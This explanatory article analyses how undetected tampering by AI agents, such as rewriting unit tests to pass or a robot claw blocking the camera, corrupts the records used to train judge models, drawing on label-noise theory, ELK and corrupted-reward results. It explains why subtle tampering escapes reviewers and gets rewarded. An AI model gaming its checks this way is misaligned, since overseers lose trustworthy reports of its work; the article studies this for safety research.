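# Undetected tampering in the outcome records used to train AI judges

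## How tampered outcomes enter a judge's training data

AI agents carry out tasks for people, such as repairing a program or moving an object with a robot arm. Developers need to know whether each task ended the way the user wanted, but people can check only a small share of the work by hand. So developers train a second model, called a judge, to do the checking, often on records of past tasks. Some of those records are wrong. If an agent made a failed task look like a success and nobody noticed, the judge learns from a failure labeled as a success. Evidence on how much damage this does comes from the theory of learning with wrong labels, experiments in which researchers plant fake successes, audits of agents' records, and fields such as accounting, where people have dealt with partly detected cheating for decades.

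A *judge*, also called a reward model, verifier or critic, is a model trained to assess whether an agent actually did the task its user wanted. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes the simplest kind. Its judge takes the user's instruction and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Other judges return a probability. In robotics, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods and found that methods with the same name measure quite different things, such as how far along a task is or which of two attempts went better. The relevant judges here are those that assess whether the agent succeeded.

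Developers use a judge's scores to pick the best of several attempts, to decide when an agent can stop trying, or to select examples for the next round of training. A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries many actions and training strengthens those that score well. Errors probably do the most harm in this last use. Liang and colleagues point out that picking among finished attempts only requires the judge to rank them correctly, whereas training exposes the judge to an agent that optimises against it.

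### Training on outcome records

An *outcome record* stores a task's goal, what the agent did, and the recorded result. That result is based on one or more *measurements*, such as a test run, a sensor reading or a reviewer's verdict. During training, the judge receives the goal and the agent's actions and outputs a probability *p* of success. The training program then computes a penalty, commonly −log *p* if the record shows success and −log(1 − *p*) if it shows failure. For *p* = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 if the record shows success and 2.3 if it shows failure. The program adjusts the judge to reduce the total penalty. The actual outcome of the task affects this calculation only through the recorded result.

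Real records are messy, but they contain information that artificial tasks lack. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected 38,241 conversations between users and a coding agent and cut them into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent signalled that it had finished. Only about 4% of the segments had a label for how much of the agent's code survived into the final version, and about 6% had a label for whether the project accepted the change. To use the unlabelled segments, the researchers also trained the judge to predict 24 features of behaviour, such as insufficient testing, which another model had labelled. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, judges trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.48 and 0.45 at predicting real outcomes, while the best judge trained with real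 records reached 0.69. On benchmark problems that the agent solved only some of the time, letting that judge choose among eight attempts gave a correct solution 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random choice.

Tallinn and Ngo would go much further and make users' evaluations a main source of supervision for later systems. Their book chapter, *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, concerns AI systems that act only on request. An agent can need billions of steps to master a difficult game, and no developer can review a general system's behaviour in every domain where people use it. Users in those domains could report that the AI misunderstood them, left something out, or acted without an instruction, which is much easier than tracing the long-term consequences of what it did. Developers already collect clicks and likes, but people click for many reasons. Direct evaluations of even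 a small fraction of an AI's behaviour would cover the tasks people give it and pick up new behaviour quickly. Tallinn and Ngo acknowledge that users may refuse to take part because of privacy concerns.

A judge trained on these evaluations then scores far more behaviour than people could review. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that some agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that having a person provide the reward for all of it is prohibitively expensive. In the best-known demonstration, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. The evaluator spent less than an hour making these choices, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience.

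### The robot claw

Tallinn and Ngo cite a warning from the same line of work. A human was rewarding an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to move the claw between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball without doing so. The evaluator's verdict was the measurement of success, and the evaluator could see only the camera's view, so the resulting feedback taught the reward model that this behaviour was good. Because somebody noticed the problem, OpenAI was able to deal with it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth.

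Automated judges have a similar weakness. Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of real robots, in which more than a third of the single camera views gave partial or insufficient evidence about the task. Hiding the decisive evidence made nearly every judge less accurate, and none had an output for reporting insufficient evidence. Most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress on views that showed nothing of the task.

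Tallinn and Ngo expect the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable. Experts already struggle to tell a blunder from a brilliant move when a strong program plays chess or Go. Supervisors can punish the manipulation they spot, but agents still have an incentive to manipulate in ways supervisors cannot easily detect. Developers also cannot collect one clean batch of evaluations early on and stop. In experiments the chapter cites, once people stopped giving new feedback, agents eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward models scored highly. A judge therefore needs a steady supply of new records from agents that are getting better at producing convincing ones.

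### Four kinds of record

*Tampering* means making measurements show success when the agent has not achieved the goal. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model rewarded for passing unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. The model may force the tests to pass instead of completing the task.

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a payroll program. If it fixes the fault and the tests pass, the record is a *real success*. If it tries but fails, and the tests fail too, the record is an *honest failure*. The agent might instead rewrite the tests so that they always pass. If a reviewer notices, they will enter the task as a failure, and the record is a case of *caught tampering*. If no one notices, the record is a *fake success*.

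Now suppose a company holds records of 10,000 tasks:

| Kind of record | Number | Did the agent achieve the goal? | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 6,000 | Yes | Success |
| Honest failure | 3,600 | No | Failure |
| Caught tampering | 100 | No | Failure |
| Fake success | 300 | No | Success |

The agent tampered 400 times and reviewers caught 100 cases, so the *detection rate*, the chance that they catch a given type of tampering, is 25%. In practice, crude and subtle tricks would have different rates, which a single average hides. The 300 missed cases make 3% of the 10,000 labels wrong. The *contamination rate*, the share of recorded successes that are fake, is 300 out of 6,300, or 4.8%. These figures are rounded for easy arithmetic, and real rates have to come from audits of agents' records.

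The company sees much less than the table shows. It has 6,300 recorded successes, 3,700 recorded failures, and a note on 100 of the failures that the agent cheated. It does not know how many of the successes are fake, or which ones. Each fake success adds a bad example to the training data and also removes a negative example of the kind the judge most needs. Liang and colleagues observe that a judge can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

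### Tampering, innocent flaws and chance

Tampering does not require intent, so the claw counts whether or not the AI had anything like a plan to deceive. Tampering is one form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measurement without doing the intended task. Some reward hacking leaves the measurement accurate. For example, an agent meant to please a website's visitors might be scored on how long they spend on the site. It could make the pages slow to get through, and the time people spend there would really go up.

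Fake successes can also arise without tampering. Wang and colleagues list several ways this happens in coding records. A project may accept a change only after the user has repaired the agent's work, yet the agent still gets credit in the record. Several conversations may feed into one accepted change, and all of them then get the same success label, even those whose code somebody later overwrote. Users may also click the wrong rating, or give a good one and find the bug afterwards. The researchers preferred to measure the share of the agent's lines that survived into the final version, because this credits each piece of work separately, but they consider that measurement noisy too. In the running example, all 300 fakes come from tampering, and no real success is labelled a failure. Real records would also contain accidental fake successes and real successes mislabelled as failures.

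The pattern of wrong labels matters more to a judge's training than their cause. *Systematic label error* depends on what the record contains, so a model can learn to predict it, whereas *random label noise* occurs by chance, whatever the record contains. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, distinguishes noise that depends on the data's features from noise that is independent of them given the true label, and notes that most existing algorithms dealt only with the independent kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty verifiers in reinforcement learning, explains that an agent can learn to trigger a systematic error, such as a verifier's bias toward a certain keyword, but not a random one.

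In the running example, if the 300 wrong labels had fallen at random among the 4,000 failed tasks, every failure would have had the same 7.5% chance of a success label, and nothing in the record would have indicated which ones got it. With tampering, 300 of the 400 tampered tasks (75%) have a success label, and none of the 3,600 honest failures do. The overall error rate is 3% in both cases. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) addresses this difference with the condition that a noisy label should stay informative about the true label for every input, rather than merely agree with it on average. The company's labels agree with the truth 97% of the time on average, but only 25% of the time on tampered tasks.

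Innocent flaws can be random or systematic. A slip of the mouse is close to random, while a set of tests that never tries a negative number is systematic, because it passes every program that fails only on negative numbers. Tampering will usually be systematic as long as the record includes the actions involved, such as the edit to the tests. If the record leaves those actions out, the judge has nothing to connect with the wrong label. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) argue in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that real verifiers tend to err systematically, whereas earlier analyses mostly assumed random errors. They therefore argue that an error rate alone is a poor guide to a verifier's quality.

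### Two things a judge could learn

A judge that looks correct may have learned the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates why with a story about an AI that runs a vault full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The diamond's owners watch through a camera, but many of the AI's plans are too complicated for them to follow. One such plan might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the owners would see the same picture as if the diamond were safe.

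The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, so they train an additional component, the reporter, to answer such questions, using cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* answers from what the AI has worked out about the room. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers. Both answer yes when the diamond is on its pedestal. If the diamond is gone but the video looks the same, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator still answers yes.

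The two reporters behave identically on the training cases, so they receive the same penalty. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find. At first sight, they thought it plausible that training would find the honest one, because the AI already needs some understanding of the room to predict what the camera will show. However, their method is to look for any believable case in which a training strategy fails, and they assume a simplified model of how the AI reasons. Their story shows that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how often it would happen. Roger and colleagues later built a dataset based on the story for experiments.

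A judge trained on outcome records could likewise learn to predict either "the agent achieved the goal" or "the record will show success". In the running example, the two predictions agree on the 9,700 records that are either untampered or have caught tampering, where the agent failed and the record shows failure. They differ on the 300 fake successes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set wrong labels aside and asked what happens when the training data are perfect, but the company's data include these 300 wrong labels.

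### Scoring a judge on the running example

A judge makes a *false positive* error when it accepts a task although the agent did not achieve the goal, and a *false negative* error when it rejects a task although the agent did. A fake success is a fault in the record that exists before any judge sees it. Roger and colleagues chose the term "fake positive" to distinguish such faults from the judge's errors.

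A hypothetical judge accepts 5,700 of the 6,000 real successes, so it has 300 false negatives, a rate of 5%. It also accepts 140 honest failures, 20 cases of caught tampering and 240 fake successes, which makes 400 false positives among 4,000 failed tasks, or 10%. It accepts 4% of the honest failures but 80% of the fakes. The company cannot see this because its records count the 240 accepted fakes as correct acceptances and the 60 rightly rejected fakes as false negatives. The false positive rate therefore appears to be 160 out of 3,700, or about 4%.

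AUROC does not require a cut-off between accepting and rejecting. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen real success higher than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. The example has 6,000 × 300 = 1.8 million such pairs, so if the real success scores higher in 1.35 million of them and there are no ties, AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Roger and colleagues apply the measure only to recorded successes, and the restriction matters. A judge that predicted every recorded result exactly would give all 6,300 recorded successes the same top score, for an AUROC of 0.5. If the real successes were compared with all 4,000 failed tasks instead, the same judge would get 0.96, because only 300 of those tasks are fakes and it would score the rest lower.

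A judge that always gives the right answer about the goal has an AUROC of 1, but on the company's records it seems to make 300 mistakes, all false negatives, for an accuracy of 97%. The judge that predicts the record accepts every fake and scores 100%, so a company choosing by accuracy on its own records would keep that one. The company could also test both judges on a *trusted subset*, meaning records whose labels it knows to be correct. This would reverse the choice only if the subset included some tampering that had at first passed as success, because both judges score 100% on real successes and honest failures.

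## Theory: what a judge learns from undetected tampering

If a judge had unlimited records and could represent any rule, the penalty used in training would determine its final scores. Take a group of records that look identical to the judge, and call the share of them that show success *q*. If the judge gives the whole group the score *s*, the average penalty is −*q* log *s* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*). This penalty is lowest where its slope, −*q*/*s* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*), is zero, which happens only when *s* = *q*. The ideal judge's score for a record is therefore the share of records like it that show success.

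Let *x* stand for everything the judge can see about a task. Assume, as in the running example, that reviewers never mark a real success as a failure. A task can then get a success label because the agent achieved the goal, or because the agent tampered and nobody noticed. The two exclude each other, so their chances add up:

*q*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *t*(*x*)

Here *r* is the chance of real success and *t* the chance of undetected tampering. Innocent measurement flaws would also add to *t*. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general formula, *q* = (1 − *a*)*r* + *b*(1 − *r*), where *a* is the chance that a real success is labeled a failure and *b* the chance that a failure is labeled a success. Setting *a* to zero gives the sum above, with *t* = *b*(1 − *r*).

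The company wants to know *r*, but training pushes the judge toward *r* + *t*. A real judge has limited data and won't match *q* exactly, so the formula gives the target of training rather than a forecast for any particular model.

### When tampering outscores honest work

In the running example, 75% of tampered tasks have a success label, so *q* is 0.75 for them, and all of it comes from *t*. The agent did the other 9,600 tasks without tampering and achieved the goal in 6,000 of them, so *q* is 0.625, and all of it comes from *r*. An ideal judge that could recognise only tampering would score tampered tasks at 0.75 and honest work at 0.625. It would therefore rank the 400 tampered tasks, all of which failed, above honest work that usually succeeds, even though only 3% of the labels are wrong.

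If reviewers catch tampering at a rate *d*, tampered tasks score 1 − *d* on average. If honest attempts succeed at a rate *h*, they score *h* on average. Tampering therefore scores higher than honest work whenever *d* is less than 1 − *h*, which here is 37.5%. Reviewers caught 100 of the 400 cases and would have had to catch 150 for the two averages to be equal. Reviewers catch some types of tampering more often than others, so each type has its own *d* to compare with 1 − *h*.

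The share of tampering that reviewers must catch also depends on how hard the task is. If honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, reviewers need to catch just over 5% of tampering for honest work to score higher on average. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, reviewers need to catch more than 80%. Undetected tampering therefore distorts a judge most on hard tasks, which are also the hardest for people to check.

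The break-even condition does not depend on the number of tampered tasks. Suppose the agent had tampered with four of the 10,000 tasks and reviewers had missed three. Only 0.03% of the labels would be wrong, but the ideal score for tampering would still be 0.75. A low contamination rate limits how many mistakes the judge makes on ordinary tasks, but it does not improve how the judge scores tampering.

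### What the judge can see

So far the judge could tell only whether the agent tampered. Its ideal scores change with what the records reveal:

| What the judge can tell from a record | Real successes | Honest failures | Tampered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Only whether the agent tampered | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Only whether the work appears to have succeeded | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
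| Both of these | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The third row describes a judge that receives the test results but not the edit that made the tests pass. Based on those results, 6,400 tasks look successful, and 6,300 of them have a success label, so the judge gives each of the 6,400 a score of 0.98. It cannot distinguish tampering from good work, but it does not rank tampering higher.

The judge in the last row does better because it ranks real successes above tampered attempts. Real successes always get a success label, while tampered attempts get one only 75% of the time. If this judge picks the best of several attempts, it will choose a tampered one only when every honest attempt has failed. With three independent honest attempts and one tampered attempt, that would happen about 5% of the time, whereas the judge in the second row would pick the tampered attempt every time.

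Tampering is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning, because an agent has to choose an approach before anyone knows how the task will turn out, so its incentive depends on the average score of each approach. Under the judge in the last row, honest work scores 1 in 62.5% of tasks and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.625, while tampering scores 0.75. The agent gains by tampering even though the judge ranks every real success higher. The incentive is much stronger under the judge that can't recognise tampering, where tampering scores 0.98 and honest work averages 0.62. Recognising tampering therefore weakens the incentive, but a detection rate of 25% is too low to remove it.

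### Why more data does not help

The ideal scores already assume unlimited data. If the company collected ten times as many records in the same way, it would have 4,000 tampered tasks. Reviewers would have missed about 3,000 of them, and *q* would still be 0.75.

Extra records reduce the statistical error. With 400 tampered tasks, the standard error of the 0.75 estimate is about 2 percentage points, and with 40,000 it is about 0.2. The gap between tampering and honest work is 12.5 points, so the original data are already enough to establish the wrong ranking. With only four tampered tasks, the standard error would be about 22 points and the judge might not learn the pattern, in which case a larger data set could make the judge worse. The company needs records with different errors, which it could get if reviewers caught more tampering or if it measured success another way.

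### Errors that fall at random

Much of the reassuring theory about wrong labels concerns errors that don't depend on the example. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. Each search gives the wrong answer with probability *η*, which is below one half and the same for every traveller.

Suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share *w* of travellers. It disagrees with the search result when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens with probability *w*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *w*)*η*, which simplifies to *η* + *w*(1 − 2*η*). The correct rule has *w* = 0 and disagrees at the rate *η*, and every worse rule disagrees more often. Given enough examples, the official can choose the rule with the fewest disagreements.

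Learning from records with errors requires a larger sample. In Angluin and Laird's bound, the number of examples grows with 1/(1 − 2*η*)², where *η* is the error rate. An error rate of 3% raises the number by about 13%, and an error rate of 40% multiplies it by 25. Angluin and Laird also show that the official need not know *η* in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidate rules estimates it.

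If 3% of the company's labels were wrong in this way, the judge would score real successes at 0.97 and all failures, tampered or not, at 0.03. It would therefore rank every real success above every failure. More data would help in this case, because the errors average out.

### Errors that depend only on the true outcome

In a somewhat more realistic model, failures and successes can be mislabeled at different rates. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues study this *class-conditional* noise in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. They show that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its cut-off. They also give ways to correct for the difference when the error rates are known.

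If the company's wrong labels had fallen evenly on all its failures, each failure's risk would be *p* = 300/4,000 = 7.5%, and the ideal score would be *q* = *r* + *p*(1 − *r*). Rearranging gives the correction:

*r* = (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

A task with no chance of real success would have a raw score of 0.075, which the formula turns into 0, and a task with a 100% chance would stay at 1. A company that wanted to accept tasks with at least a 50% chance of real success would raise its cut-off on the raw score from 0.5 to 0.5375.

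Applied to the tampered records, the same correction gives (0.75 − 0.075)/0.925 = 0.73 for tampered tasks, where the right answer is 0. For untampered tasks it gives (0.625 − 0.075)/0.925 = 0.59, although the uncorrected 0.625 was right. The gap in favour of tampering grows from 12.5 points to 13.5.

For any *p* below 1, the formula subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number, so the scores keep their order and AUROC stays the same.

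Natarajan and colleagues also build the correction into training, by changing the penalty so that the errors cancel on average. With *a* = 0, the penalty for a recorded success stays the same. The penalty for a recorded failure becomes the usual penalty minus *p* times the penalty for a success label, all divided by 1 − *p*. The average penalty for tampered tasks is then lowest at a score of 0.73, so an ideal learner gives the same result as when the correction is applied to the scores.

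The company could get the right answer by using separate error rates. With a rate of 75% for tampered tasks and zero for the rest, the same formula gives 0 and 0.625. But the company doesn't have the information this requires, which is which tasks involved tampering and how often reviewers missed it.

### Estimating the error rate from the records

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) bears on whether the company could discover from its own records that something is wrong. It sets out when a learner can work out the unknown rate of label errors in each class without any trusted labels. The motivating problem comes from nuclear safeguards. Neutron detectors also pick up gamma rays, and the fission that produces neutrons produces gamma rays too, so nobody can collect a pure sample of neutron pulses. However, the gamma rays in the neutron sample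 are representative of gamma rays in general.

Their method uses this fact to find the largest share of one pile of examples that could be a sample from the other pile. The answer is correct only if the contamination shares of the two piles add up to less than 1 and neither true class is a mixture containing the other.

The failures that tampering records as successes are not a representative sample of all failures. In the running example, 97% of the recorded failures are honest ones, and no honest failure appears among the recorded successes. If the records let a learner recognise honest failures, the largest share of recorded successes that could be a sample of recorded failures is zero, so the method would give a contamination rate of zero when the true rate is 4.8%. Blanchard and colleagues exclude noise that depends on the record, so their theorem still holds, but a company relying on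 the method could wrongly conclude that its labels are clean.

### Errors that depend on the record

Angluin and Laird give a small example of what goes wrong when the error rate varies between examples. In terms of smuggling, suppose there are two types of traveller and both are smugglers. One type makes up 10% of travellers, and searches give the wrong answer for it 60% of the time. The other makes up 90%, with an error rate of 48%. The correct rule, that everyone is a smuggler, disagrees with 49.2% of the search results. A rule that clears the rare type disagrees with only 47.2%. The wrong rule fits better because searches of the rare type are wrong more than half the time, even though the average error rate is below one half.

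The company's records have the same structure with less noise. A judge that accepts real successes and all tampering fits the labels better than one that is always right about the goal, because it disagrees with only the 100 caught cases, or 1% of the labels, rather than 3%.

Label errors can be more likely on some records than on others without changing the best accept-or-reject decisions. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds if, for each record, the chance of a wrong label is below one half and is the same whether the record is a real success or a real failure. Such errors move every score toward 0.5 but never past it. Tampering breaks both conditions because reviewers give a wrong label to tampered failures 75% of the time and never give one to a real success.

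Keeping the ranking intact requires stronger conditions. Menon and colleagues show that the order of the scores survives when labelling errors are most common on borderline cases, provided that the rates of false successes and false failures also change in a suitable way as the work gets better. These conditions fit a reviewer who gets confused by close calls, but not false successes that occur only among weak work. The paper includes an example of that kind in which the order breaks down. Suppose a failed task has a 50% chance of being labelled a success if its chance of real success was at most 50%, and no chance otherwise. Work with a 40% chance of real success then scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, while work with a 60% chance scores 0.6.

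The records still contain usable information in this case. Menon and colleagues require only that the two error rates for a record add up to less than 1, and for tampered tasks those rates add up to 0.75. A learner that knew the rates for every kind of record could recover *r* exactly, but the labels alone do not supply them.

### Errors chosen by an adversary

In the harshest model, an opponent supplies each example with probability *η* and can choose any example and any label. Otherwise, the learner gets a correct example. Angluin and Laird report that Kearns and Li showed in 1987 that, for a very wide range of problems, no method can guarantee an error rate of *ε* when *η* is at least *ε*. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives the exact limit on *η* as *ε*/(1 + *ε*) for a learner that outputs one fixed rule.

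The limit comes from an opponent who makes two rules impossible to tell apart. Suppose the rules differ on a share *ε* of examples, and the opponent supplies a share *η* of the training data. Correct examples on which the rules differ then arrive at a rate of (1 − *η*)*ε*. If the opponent supplies the same examples with the opposite labels at the same rate, the learner has equal evidence for both rules. This requires *η* = (1 − *η*)*ε*, so *η* = *ε*/(1 + *ε*).

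For *η* = 3%, no method can guarantee an error rate below about 3.1%. Tampered tasks make up only 4% of the total, so a judge could accept three quarters of them, make no mistakes on honest work, and still stay within that rate. The guarantee also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, but tampering can become much more common than 4% once an agent trains against the judge.

The random models are too optimistic about an agent that tampers to get a good score, but the worst case is probably too pessimistic, because such an agent isn't usually trying to sabotage the judge's training.

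### Two explanations for the same records

The formula *q* = *r* + *t* has one observed quantity and two unknown ones. One explanation for the 400 tasks in which the agent rewrote the tests is that it failed all of them and reviewers missed 75% of the failures. Another is that the old tests were out of date, rewriting them was part of the job, and the agent succeeded at 300 tasks and failed at 100. Apart from the reviewers' notes on the cases they caught, the records would be the same under both explanations.

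In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a theorem about agents that face this kind of ambiguity. In their model, an agent moves between states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function determines the reward the agent observes there. Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best possible agent would have.

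The theorem is a "no free lunch" result. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst agent. To prove it, Everitt and colleagues pair each world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of *R* becomes 1 − *R* and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100.

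Suppose the best possible total in each world is 100 and the worst is 0. An agent that earns 70 in one world earns 30 in the other, so its worst-case regret is 70. The best it can do is earn 50 in each. Without further information, the robot is in this position, because the shower reading may be false, or it may be true and the reading for baking cakes may be false.

Allowing every conceivable kind of corruption is an extreme assumption, and Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising. Their next theorem is more troubling because it holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can move around freely, and high true rewards are common. Under these assumptions, they construct cases in which two corrupt states out of *n* are enough to produce an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, or 0.99 with 100 states. This applies both to an agent that pursues observed reward and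 to one that treats observed reward as evidence and tries to work out the true reward.

The construction again uses two worlds with the same observations. After exploring, the agent settles on whichever state seems best. In the second world, that state is worth almost nothing, and the state with the lowest reading is worth 1. The agent can't discover its mistake, so it stays there for good. These worst cases show that having only a few corrupt states offers no protection by itself when an agent is free to seek one out, but they don't show how often an ordinary agent would end up in such a case.

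### Information that resolves the ambiguity

The agent gets stuck because it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence against which to check a high reward from a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about a state from other sources, for example occasional careful evaluations by a person, the actions of a supervisor, or stories that describe how people value different outcomes.

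An agent can provably learn all the true rewards in a finite time if it can observe each state's reward either from a place known to be safe from corruption or from more than 2*k* places of which at most *k* are corrupt. In the second case, the majority of the observations is always right, so three places are enough if at most one may be corrupt.

For a company with tampered records, the safe place corresponds to a trusted check, and the majority vote corresponds to several measurements, such as the test results, a log of file changes and a review by someone who did not see the tests. The vote's value depends entirely on the limit *k*. If the reviewer relies on the test results, a single edit to the tests can corrupt both the results and the review, and the fake result would then win the vote two to one.

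Everitt and colleagues also consider *quantilisation*, in which an agent chooses at random among options that look good enough rather than choosing the one that looks best. This reduces the damage when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the running example, a random choice from the 6,400 tasks that appear successful would pick a tampered one 6.25% of the time. Quantilisation does not correct the judge's errors, but it makes an agent less likely to concentrate on them.

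### Learning with a few verified records

Trusted checks are expensive, so it matters how much a few of them can help. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study a learner with a large untrusted data set and a small verified one. In their *semi-verified* model, all the verified points come from the true distribution, as does a share *α* of the untrusted points. The remaining untrusted points can be anything, including points chosen by an adversary.

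The untrusted data can still be useful when *α* is below one half. Bad points that resemble the good ones can shift the answer only a little, so any that shift it a lot must look different, and an algorithm can separate them into their own cluster. But it may not be able to identify which cluster is the real one. Charikar and colleagues therefore have the algorithm produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and use the verified points to choose among them. The number of verified points needed to choose among *m* candidates grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

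Under a strict reading of the definition, the company's *α* is 25%, the same as its detection rate, even though 97% of its labels are correct. This is because the correctly labelled records are not a fair sample of its tasks. Tampering occurs in 4% of all tasks, so a fair sample with correct labels would contain 4% tampered tasks marked as failures. The company has only 100 such records, which is enough for a fair sample of 2,500. If reviewers had caught no tampering, *α* would be zero and the theory would give no guarantee.

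The verified records must also come from the same mix of tasks that the judge will face, and whoever checks them must be able to identify the true outcomes despite the tampering.

Even a fair sample may need to be larger than the logarithm suggests. Suppose two judges on the list differ only in that one accepts tampering and the other rejects it. Only a tampered task can distinguish them. If 4% of tasks involve tampering, the company must verify about 74 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of including at least one tampered task. If the figure is 0.4%, it must verify about 750. Checking records in which the agent modified the tests would be far more efficient, but only for finding a kind of tampering that someone has already thought of.

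Charikar and colleagues prove their main results for convex problems, such as estimating an average, where training can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Training a large neural network as a judge is not a convex problem, so their bounds don't carry over directly. The theory is also incomplete for simpler problems. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that a learner can get useful guarantees with far fewer verified points than the data have dimensions, but that earlier algorithms produced lists of rather inaccurate candidates, which made the learner's final choice inaccurate too. It describes the best achievable error rate for semi-verified learning as an open question.

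## Theory: what a judge learns from the tampering that was caught

The company's notes on the 100 caught cases are its only direct evidence of what tampering looks like. They would be representative of the 300 missed cases only if reviewers were equally likely to notice every kind of tampering, and they usually aren't.

Let *z*(*x*) be the chance that the agent tampered on a task whose record looks like *x*, and let *e*(*x*) be the detection rate for tampering of that appearance. Undetected tampering, the *t* of the earlier formula, then has a chance of *z*(1 − *e*), so the chance of a recorded success is

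*q*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *z*(*x*)(1 − *e*(*x*))

The chance that the record carries a note of caught tampering is *z*(*x*)*e*(*x*).

Suppose the 400 tampered tasks are of two types. In crude tampering, the agent replaces the payroll program's tests with ones that always pass. In subtle tampering, it changes the expected figure in one test to match the program's wrong answer.

| | Crude | Subtle | All tampering |
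|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered tasks | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Caught | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Missed | 24 | 276 | 300 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 1.4% | 25% |
| Ideal judge's score | 0.20 | 0.986 | 0.75 |

An ideal judge that can tell the two types apart scores crude tampering at 20% and subtle tampering at 98.6%. The agent failed at all 400 tasks, so the difference reflects what the judge has learned about which tampering gets noticed, not the quality of the work. Honest work scores 62.5% on average, so training an agent against this judge penalizes crude tampering and rewards subtle tampering.

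A judge that recognises tampering but cannot distinguish the two types would score both at 0.75, because the 96 crude cases that were caught also lower its score for subtle tampering. A judge that can distinguish them loses this accidental benefit. Even if reviewers had caught all 120 crude cases, raising the overall detection rate to 31%, that judge would still score subtle tampering at 0.986.

### Caught cases as a biased sample

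*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives a formula for this bias. A type's share of caught cases is its share of all cases times its detection rate, divided by the average detection rate. Crude tampering makes up 30% of all tampering and is caught 80% of the time, compared with an average of 25%, so it makes up 96% of caught cases (30% × 80/25). Subtle tampering makes up 70% of all tampering but only 4% of caught cases.

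Among the missed cases the proportions are nearly reversed, with 92% subtle and 8% crude. Someone who studied only the caught cases would therefore understand crude tampering well, though most of it has been removed from the training data, and would have a poor understanding of the mostly subtle tampering that remains.

Other fields have the same problem. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that a medical record lists a disease only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on the severity of the symptoms and the patient's social and economic circumstances. In accounting, the public record shows which firms a regulator caught. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014) warn in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* that an ordinary regression on such a record can only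 show what predicts getting caught cheating.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled records

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is the branch of machine learning for data in which some members of a class are labelled and everything else may or may not belong to it. Here the "positive" class is tampering, and the 100 caught cases are the labelled positives. The other 9,900 records are unlabelled, because the absence of a note may mean that the agent was honest or that nobody noticed the tampering.

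The best-known method comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database but were missing from it. The database listed proteins that belonged, but no biologist had compiled a list of proteins that didn't belong.

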